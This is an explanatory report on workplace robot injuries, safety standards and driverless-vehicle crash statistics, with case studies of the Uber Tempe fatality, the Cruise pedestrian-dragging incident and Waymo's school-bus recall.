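The calculated minimum distance is accurate only if its inputs are. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of an arm that moves at 5 meters per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second. The resulting minimum distance is 0.236 meters, before allowing for the sensor's errors and blind edge. But the example uses a stopping distance of 5 centimeters, and an arm braking evenly from that speed over a tenth of a second would travel 25 centimeters. Correcting this nearly doubles the minimum distance, to 0.44 meters.

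A sharp tool hardly affects this calculation as long as the engineer measures from its tip. If the engineer measures from the end of the arm instead, a 20-centimeter blade reduces the worker's margin by 20 centimeters.

Factories may not have a spare meter or two around every robot. Umbreit warned that the safety distances required under a related European standard were mostly missing in practice. One solution is to track people continuously, so the robot responds to where they are and how they move. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites systems that can keep working with a person about 0.2 meters away. But these systems depend on measurements of the person's position, so a late or missing measurement matters more.

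### The 2025 standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that build complete robot cells. The 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts.

The distance formula is now in a "normative" annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow. The body limits are in an "informative" annex, which is officially guidance. But the main text refers to those limits and requires engineers to measure forces and pressures, so Hartmann and colleagues regard them as essential in practice. The new edition also requires protection against unauthorized changes to safety settings and defines a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped machine from starting again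 without a deliberate reset.

The US counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, replaced a 2012 standard and matches the new international text, according to ANSI, the American standards body. A robot system can meet a standard without having been inspected. Umbreit noted in 2019 that Germany didn't require industrial robot systems to be tested, even those designed to share a workspace with people.

The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It states that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application", as quoted in Packaging News' *What's in a name?*. The same arm could be safe to work beside when it is moving cardboard boxes slowly and dangerous when it is holding a knife. This complicates injury counts, because the arm's brand and model don't show how the employer had set it up.

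### What the Ohio figure counts

Suresh and colleagues classed 815 of Ohio's 1,076 robot claims (75.7%) as "collaborative" and only 34 as "autonomous" or "automatic". They couldn't determine the type of robot in the rest. The 75.7% figure doesn't necessarily mean that collaborative robots cause three-quarters of robot injuries.

That is impossible because the claims start in 2001, and one of the first collaborative arms, the UR5, went on sale in 2009, at first only in Denmark and Germany (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, *Working Safely with Robot Workers*). By 2012, several carmakers had put collaborative robots on their assembly lines.

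Suresh and colleagues don't give the number of collaborative claims for each year, but their other figures allow a rough check. There were at least 74 robot claims in 2001, and no year had fewer than 29. At least 277 claims therefore came from before 2009, leaving at most 799 from 2009 onward. Even if all of those involved a collaborative arm, at least 16 of the 815 "collaborative" claims must predate the UR5.

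The true number is surely much higher. If claims had been spread evenly over the 20 years, about 430 would have come before 2009, and the actual pre-2009 count is probably larger because claims were falling. Even after 2009, most robots in Ohio's factories were presumably still ordinary industrial ones.

The coding method explains this. Reviewers read narratives of one to three sentences and chose "collaborative" if the case involved work such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, even though robots have done all of those jobs behind fences for decades. Welders were also the largest occupational group among the claimants, with 123 claims.

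The collaborative label also didn't depend on evidence of an open workspace. The reviewers could establish that the robot was uncaged in only 336 claims, so in at least 479 of the 815 collaborative claims, the robot was caged or the narrative didn't make clear whether it was. This doesn't prove that the robots were conventional, since a robot designed to share a workspace may still have a partial fence.

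The 75.7% is best read as the share of claims in which someone was hurt in connection with one of these jobs. It suggests that safety efforts should cover people who load parts or weld beside robots as well as those who repair them. It doesn't show whether collaborative robots are more or less dangerous than other robots.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that the fall in claims may be evidence that the 2012 and 2016 safety standards for collaborative applications worked. The "collaborative" code weakens this explanation because it doesn't identify which claims involved robots covered by those standards, and they would need to know that to test it.

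### Looking for collaborative robots elsewhere

Studies from other countries don't appear to fill the gap:

- **Germany.** Umbreit's insurer analyzed 52 severe accidents at industrial robot installations from 2009 to 2016, sorted by what was happening at the time. Production and faults made up 77%, and maintenance and cleaning only 10%. Clearing a jam probably counts as a production fault in that scheme, so the figures don't necessarily conflict with the American ones. There is no separate figure for collaborative robots.
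- **France.** Fage and Salotti (2020), in *Analyse de Risques en Robotique*, used accidents from the database of INRS, the national workplace safety institute. They were interested in how operators lose track of what is going on around them, not in comparing types of robot.
- **Finland.** Suresh and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Malm and colleagues on learning from robot accidents. It came out only a year after the UR5 went on sale, so it could hardly have covered many collaborative arms.
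- **South Korea.** *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019, of which 355 were in manufacturing. The years are late enough to include collaborative robots, but the study treats industrial robots as one group.

*Kollaborierende Roboter*, an article for German company doctors, also notes how little information there is about injuries from collisions with collaborative robots.

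The lack of reports could mean that these robots rarely hurt people badly. The force limits are based on the onset of pain, so a robot that stays within them should cause few injuries serious enough for OSHA's file. But reports would also be lacking if collaborative robots did cause serious injuries and were described in the narratives only as "robots". Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the model number, which would help, but investigators would also need to know the tool, the speed and whether the robot relied on a force limit or a safe distance.

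For now, inspectors' experience is probably a better guide than injury counts. Umbreit listed the common problems with collaborative setups as edges that can shear a finger, grippers unsuited to work near people, and excessive speed where the robot could clamp someone. He linked the excessive speed to cycle times. A force-limited robot is slow, and an employer who wants more parts per hour has a reason to speed it up.

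These are mistakes in setting up the robot, and they can all happen without an unexpected restart. If they cause injuries, collaborative robots probably do typically fail differently from fenced ones: the robot moves when the worker expects, but its tool or settings make contact more harmful than anyone intended. This is a reasonable guess based on the engineering, not a finding from accident records.

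### Mobile robots

The evidence on mobile robots is better, though still thin. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues attributed 23 of the 77 severe accidents to mobile robots. These accidents led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet, whereas stationary robots mostly injured fingers, heads and torsos. This is probably because vehicles and their forks are close to the floor, while fixed arms work at the height of a person's hands and chest.

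Mobile robots account for 30% of the accidents in that study but only 64 (5.9%) of the Ohio claims. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Ohio claims start in 2001 and the severe injury reports in 2015, when mobile robots were presumably more common. The Ohio claims may also leave out some mobile robot injuries. Only four robot claims come from transportation, warehousing and utilities combined, perhaps because some big warehouse operators insure themselves. A collision with a heavy vehicle may also be more likely to put someone in hospital than a typical accident with a robot arm. These percentages don't show how dangerous a mobile robot is per hour of use.

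The clearest account of a death is the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). A water-bottling company used driverless forklifts that navigated using lasers and reflectors. A forklift stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstacle. It restarted automatically once the obstacle was gone, unless someone had pressed the emergency stop.

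The obstacle was often plastic wrap that had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks. On December 9, 2015, an alarm sounded and a 45-year-old dock coordinator went to deal with it. Investigators believe he bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out the plastic without pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the system reset, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle's wheel cover.

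A colleague heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the forklift. The forklift then started moving again, and the colleague ran over and pressed the emergency stop.

This is almost the same accident as the 1987 palletizer death, in which a worker moved a bag that was blocking a light beam. Both machines were designed to move once a sensor was clear, and in each case the person who cleared it was in the machine's path.

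The investigators mainly recommended training and spot checks. The manufacturer's manual required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle, signs on the vehicle warned people not to stand under the forks, and state rules already required employers to keep workers out from under them. But employees said the plastic strips frequently set off alarms, and a safe procedure that takes longer is easy to skip when it has to be repeated so often. According to Claims Journal, the plant later bought long-handled cutting tools so that workers could remove the plastic without getting under the forks.

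A more reliable fix would be to require a manual restart after every stop of this kind. For robot arms that stop when a person approaches, Umbreit lists a requirement that they not restart automatically while someone is in the detection area. A rule that relied on the same sensors would have failed here, because the detection area was too small to include the man under the forks. Someone would have to press a restart button from a place where they could see under the forks.

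Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, the main international standard, wouldn't have settled the matter because it excludes applications involving mobile platforms. The United States has a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, but its first two parts date from 2020 and 2023, years after this death.

Other accidents also resemble those with fixed robots. In one Ohio claim, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes an operator who bumped a demolition robot's remote control against the machine while moving its power cable. The robot moved and pinned him against a wall. Demolition robots travel, but a person drives them, so this accident is closer to the 1994 case in which a worker apparently activated a robot with the controls he was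 holding.

Some features of mobile robots, such as blind spots, are new or at least much more important than before. Many of the fixed robots that killed people had no way of detecting a person. The forklift had sensors, but they covered its path of travel, and the danger came from above. Someone who has often watched a vehicle stop for people may reasonably assume that it can detect them everywhere, so partial sensor coverage is hazardous in a way that a fence isn't.

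Mobile robots also share routes with people. The area a fixed robot can reach stays the same, so an employer can mark it on the floor or fence it off. A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it and can include people walking down an aisle who don't work with the robot and have never been trained on it, and lockout doesn't protect them.

Even a worker who locks out one vehicle can be hit by another. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* describes a worker who was working on an automated guided vehicle on June 12, 2021, when another one approached and hit him in the leg with its forks. The account doesn't record whether he had locked out the first vehicle, but doing so would not have stopped the second.

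*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* found a similar pattern, which it called "secondary robot intrusion", among seven in an analysis of 303 accident reports. Unexpected activation was the most common pattern, at more than 60% of accidents, and remained so as robot designs changed.

Neighboring robots can also endanger workers in a fixed cell, as in the 2018 case where a worker watched three arms run and then stepped into the path of one. But an employer can cut power to a whole cell at one switch. A warehouse fleet may have no such switch near the person doing the repair, and stopping every vehicle would stop work throughout the building. The employer would have to move the broken vehicle off the route before anyone worked on it, or block the aisle in a way the other vehicles' navigation system recognized.

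## What do crash reports show about driverless vehicles as a whole?

Driverless vehicles have much fuller accident records than warehouse robots, because NHTSA makes companies report even fairly minor crashes. In most reported crashes, a human driver hit a driverless vehicle that was stopped or moving slowly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. Its cars crash less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but the size of the difference depends on how researchers count human crashes.

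### The mix of crashes

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the automated driving system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's analysts used the narratives and coded data to assign each crash a type. Cars and other light vehicles accounted for 1,437 crashes. The last two columns of the table cover only those in which the system was still driving at impact.

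| Crash type | All light vehicles (1,437) | No safety driver (1,033) | Safety driver aboard (272) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | 25% | 57% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 21% | 23% | 11% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | 23% | 11% |
| Single vehicle, forward impact | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Everything else | 18% | 18% | 13% |

The other vehicle hit the automated one in 97% of the rear-end crashes, 94% of the same-direction sideswipes and 95% of the crashes in which a vehicle was reversing. The automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged.

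In the 144 forward impacts, by contrast, the automated vehicle did the hitting, and 77% involved a stationary object. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) reports that, for vehicles without a safety driver, just over half involved debris, speed bumps, gate arms, or hanging chains and cables. In one case, debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car kept driving. Pedestrians made up about 5%. Because most of the forward impacts involved stationary objects, they are probably better evidence of what the vehicles fail to detect than the rear-end crashes are. Human drivers also hit chains and debris but rarely report it.

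The mix of crashes changed as companies removed safety drivers. Vehicles without a safety driver accounted for 5% of the crashes in 2021, 14% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 89% in the first half of 2025. Rear-end crashes are a much smaller share of these vehicles' crashes, mainly because sideswipes and backing crashes are a larger share. Robotaxis spend time at curbs and in parking lots, where test cars had less reason to stop. Nearly a quarter of the same-direction sideswipes of vehicles without a safety driver happened during a passenger pickup, compared with none for vehicles with one.

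The companies and cities in the data changed over the same years, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of removing the safety driver.

### Why being hit doesn't settle fault

In one of Espeland's sideswipe examples, a robotaxi had stopped at the curb when its passenger opened the rear door into the path of a passing SUV. The SUV drove into the stationary robotaxi, but the SUV's driver may have had no chance to avoid the door.

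Rear-end crashes can be just as ambiguous. People usually blame the driver behind for following too closely, but how hard the front car brakes also matters. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 mph, 13.4 meters apart, which is a gap of one second. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes hard, and needs about 33 meters in total to stop. If the front car brakes gently and stops over 30 meters, the driver behind has 43 meters, which is enough. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and stops in 11 meters, the driver behind has less than 25 meters and hits it, even though the following distance was the same and too short both times. Most people would excuse the front car for braking hard to avoid a child, but they might not if it braked for a plastic bag.

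Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which auto insurers fund, tried to judge responsibility separately from who hit whom. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 53 rear-end crashes serious enough for someone to have called the police. The automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in three, but the researchers thought it was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, they thought the automated vehicle might be mainly responsible even though the other vehicle ran into it.

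The companies write these narratives, and their wording can mislead a reader. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared a language model's reading of the narratives with separate data on which part of each vehicle made contact. The contact data identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle hit the other one. The model recognized only seven of them, even though its instructions were to ignore fault and consider only the contact.

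Jang therefore used the contact data to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit, so among human drivers the ratio of hitting to being hit is one to one. For vehicles without a safety driver, in crashes with a notable injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about 12 times hitting another vehicle for every 100 times being hit.

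### Does unexpected braking invite crashes?

That low ratio could mean automated vehicles rarely run into the car in front. It could also mean they brake or stop in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, and so get rear-ended more often.

NHTSA's data offers some evidence against the braking explanation. When another driver rear-ended a vehicle with no safety driver, the vehicle was already stopped in 78% of cases and slowing down in 9%. But the published figures don't distinguish a vehicle that had been waiting at a red light from one that had stopped abruptly a second earlier for no good reason.

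Jang looked for signs of the problem by comparing how often automated and human-driven vehicles were stationary when they were hit. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% of automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the figures were 52% and 65%. Jang concluded that the data doesn't show a braking bias in rear-end crashes. The rear-end figures are reasonable evidence against unexpected stopping but weak evidence against unexpected braking. A car hit while braking hard is still moving, so abrupt braking would produce roughly this pattern, with a higher share of automated vehicles moving when hit.

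Crash rates are a better test. If Waymo's cars braked so strangely that they caused crashes, other drivers would rear-end them more often per mile than they rear-end human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often (rate ratio 0.60, interval 0.35 to 1.03). The interval just includes no difference, but a large increase looks unlikely.

Still, Waymo has improved least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 88 rear-end crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 169, a 48% reduction, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The smaller reduction may be mostly because a car waiting at a light can do little about an inattentive driver behind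 it. Some unnecessary braking by Waymo's cars could also be offsetting other improvements, but an investigator would need speed and braking records to find out.

In response to concerns about unexpected stops, Waymo says its analysis already includes the resulting collisions, but it includes them only if another vehicle touches the Waymo. It leaves out a crash in which a Waymo stops suddenly, the car behind it stops in time, and a third car hits that second car. Waymo has a good reason to exclude these crashes, since police data doesn't count human-driven vehicles that avoided contact either. But if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do, Waymo's comparison with human drivers wouldn't show it.

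### Building a human benchmark

Companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so crash rates are available only for Waymo. To include the other companies, Jang compared the mix of crash types across all driverless operators with the national mix for human drivers, although Waymo still accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. This comparison can't show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often overall.

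To calculate a fair human rate, researchers have to match several things:

- **Roads.** Waymo's cars didn't use freeways without a safety driver during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, who work for Waymo, have since produced separate human benchmarks for freeways.
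- **Units.** A fleet's crash count is a count of its own vehicles, so the human figure must also count vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one. Using the lower figure would make a driverless fleet look much worse than it is.
- **Severity.** Waymo reports scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. Researchers can either discard those scrapes or add an estimate of the crashes that people don't report.

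Teoh and colleagues excluded minor crashes by judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the vehicle's sensors and the company name on its side. They kept 64 of 372 eligible crashes involving Waymo cars without a safety driver, including those they considered borderline.

Those cars had driven about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of 2024. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years. The rates per million miles are:

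Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28

Humans: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06

Rate ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.315

Waymo's crash rate was therefore about 68% lower. A count of 64 could easily have been 55 or 75 by chance, while chance barely affects a count of 900,000. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of (1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125. Multiplying that by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 1.28. Dividing and multiplying the ratio, 0.315, by this factor gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, matching the published interval.

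Smaller crash counts give much wider intervals. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure depends on two crashes, and its interval runs from 63% to 98%. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure also depends on two crashes.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the researchers' decisions about which crashes to exclude affect the result more. If they had kept all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable might be one reason for the differences between cities.

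But Waymo would need about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so Teoh and colleagues would have to be wrong about nearly half of the 308 they discarded. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in 16% of the discarded crashes. If the same share applied to Waymo's discarded crashes, adding all the police-involved ones back would still leave its rate about 44% lower than the human rate.

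### Waymo's newer figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. The company's main comparisons cover injuries and airbag deployments, and it provides figures for minor damage in separate downloads. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

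| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. The latest journal version, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. IIHS paid for its own study, which it has submitted to a journal, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions, so no comparison is fully independent of the company.

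The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% there for all police-reportable crashes, and 76% for injury crashes. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its best result in any city. Its human benchmark explains this result, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo's own crash rate in the city is about average for its fleet.

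Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo's researchers divide the reported rate by 0.68. Dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 gives almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks in two cities. The Phoenix rate rises from 1.33 to 1.96 (Waymo's is 1.95), and the Los Angeles rate from 1.73 to 2.54 (Waymo's is 2.49). The San Francisco rate rises only to 1.87.

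Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. The IIHS figures cover the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach makes sense in principle because crowded streets have more crashes per mile. But San Francisco supplies more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, so the headline figure depends heavily on this adjustment. Using 1.87 instead of 6.71 would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%, which is still large. Only a much bigger error in the benchmark would eliminate it.

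### Empty cars, easy roads and bad drivers

Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their comparison. Jang estimated that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes an injury. Empty cars therefore make the injury rates look better, but they don't affect the comparison of all police-reportable crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the improvement.

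Another objection is that the cars drive in easier conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody has the mileage for each speed limit or time of day, so researchers can't adjust for either. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Results from these cities may not hold on snowy roads or for another company's cars.

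Streetsblog also argues that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that outperforming the average driver doesn't make a vehicle "safe", but they think comparing the cars with how people actually drive is still useful. Waymo points out that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

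Insurance data allows a partial test against a higher standard than the average human driver. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving newer cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re did that research with Waymo. The test is partial because drivers of newer cars can still be drunk or distracted.

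### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any company's automated vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Human drivers in their comparison areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 22 per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

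At the same rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo drove through June 2026. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful test. Its category for serious injuries and deaths contains three crashes, so at most three crashes in its comparison were fatal. However, Waymo leaves out crashes for which it couldn't get the police report. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

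## What do investigations find when the driverless vehicle itself is at fault?

Crash rates show how often driverless vehicles collide, but not why. The explanations come from a much smaller set of documents: federal investigators' reports, recall filings, and reviews that companies commission after a bad crash. These usually trace the failure to a particular stage of driving. The software can fail to recognize nearby people and objects (perception), misjudge where they will go next (prediction), or choose the wrong response (planning). It can also do the wrong thing after a collision. The person supposed to step in, in the driver's seat or at a remote desk, can miss the problem or make it worse.

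### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at close to 45 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. This federal agency looks for the causes of accidents but can't fine anyone or order a recall. Uber gave the NTSB the car's recorded data, which let investigators reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

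| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's path | Car at 44 mph; driver has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, which measures distance with lasers) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | No response |
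| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Car suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Car sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Driver turns the wheel; car at 39 mph |

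The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and a typical goal for that type of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along a lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

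The software held off braking for one second after it finally predicted a collision. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert the driver until the second was up. By then the software couldn't prevent a crash within its braking limits. Uber had programmed the car to slow gently in that situation rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

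A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that this second mattered less than it appears to. When it began, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 meters per second. The software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared. Braking that hard immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 meters per second

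But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 meters per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With both limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. To stop in time, it needed around 42 meters, or roughly two seconds' warning. Two seconds before impact, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, so the prediction failure was probably the decisive one.

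The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true results might be worse, but this standard safety feature would still have given her a much better chance.

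The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the video it had of its drivers. Like the factory workers who skipped lockout, she had broken a rule that her employer wasn't enforcing.

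NHTSA's crash reporting order didn't exist yet, but a one-line report would have read something like "test vehicle in automated mode struck a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk at night", which is accurate but makes the pedestrian sound responsible. There was also little warning in Uber's earlier record. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber.

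Uber then changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a crash. It also restored Volvo's emergency braking, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber gave up developing its own driverless cars in 2020, when it agreed to sell the unit to its rival Aurora.

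### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the published version of Exponent's analysis is partly redacted, so outsiders can't check all of it.

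According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. It classified the crash as a side impact, as Fortune (2024) reported, and began to pull over.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but it is very dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over or stay stopped depending on the collision, and the perception errors led to the wrong response. Cruise acknowledged in its recall notice, which NHTSA quotes in closing its own investigation, that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The recall covered 950 vehicles.

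A one-line crash report would probably have left out the most serious failure. It might have read "robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then stopped", and a reader would reasonably have blamed the other driver. Fortune reported that Cruise gave some regulators a similar account at first, mentioning only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian.

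Cruise tried to show regulators a video that included the dragging. But connection problems kept some of them from seeing it, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Cruise mentioned both the pullover and the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

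Regulators and prosecutors judged Cruise more harshly than Quinn Emanuel did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise acknowledged. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal case in which it admitted giving the agency a false report.

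Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and extends stop signs. Drivers must stop and stay stopped, usually in both directions. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta and thought similar ones had very likely happened before.

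Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

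The car had detected the bus, but a prediction error led to a planning error, in which the rule about keeping clear of buses overrode the rule about stopping for them. The keep-clear feature had existed before August, but according to Waymo it caused this problem only when combined with the new prediction method. A test of either part alone could easily have missed the problem.

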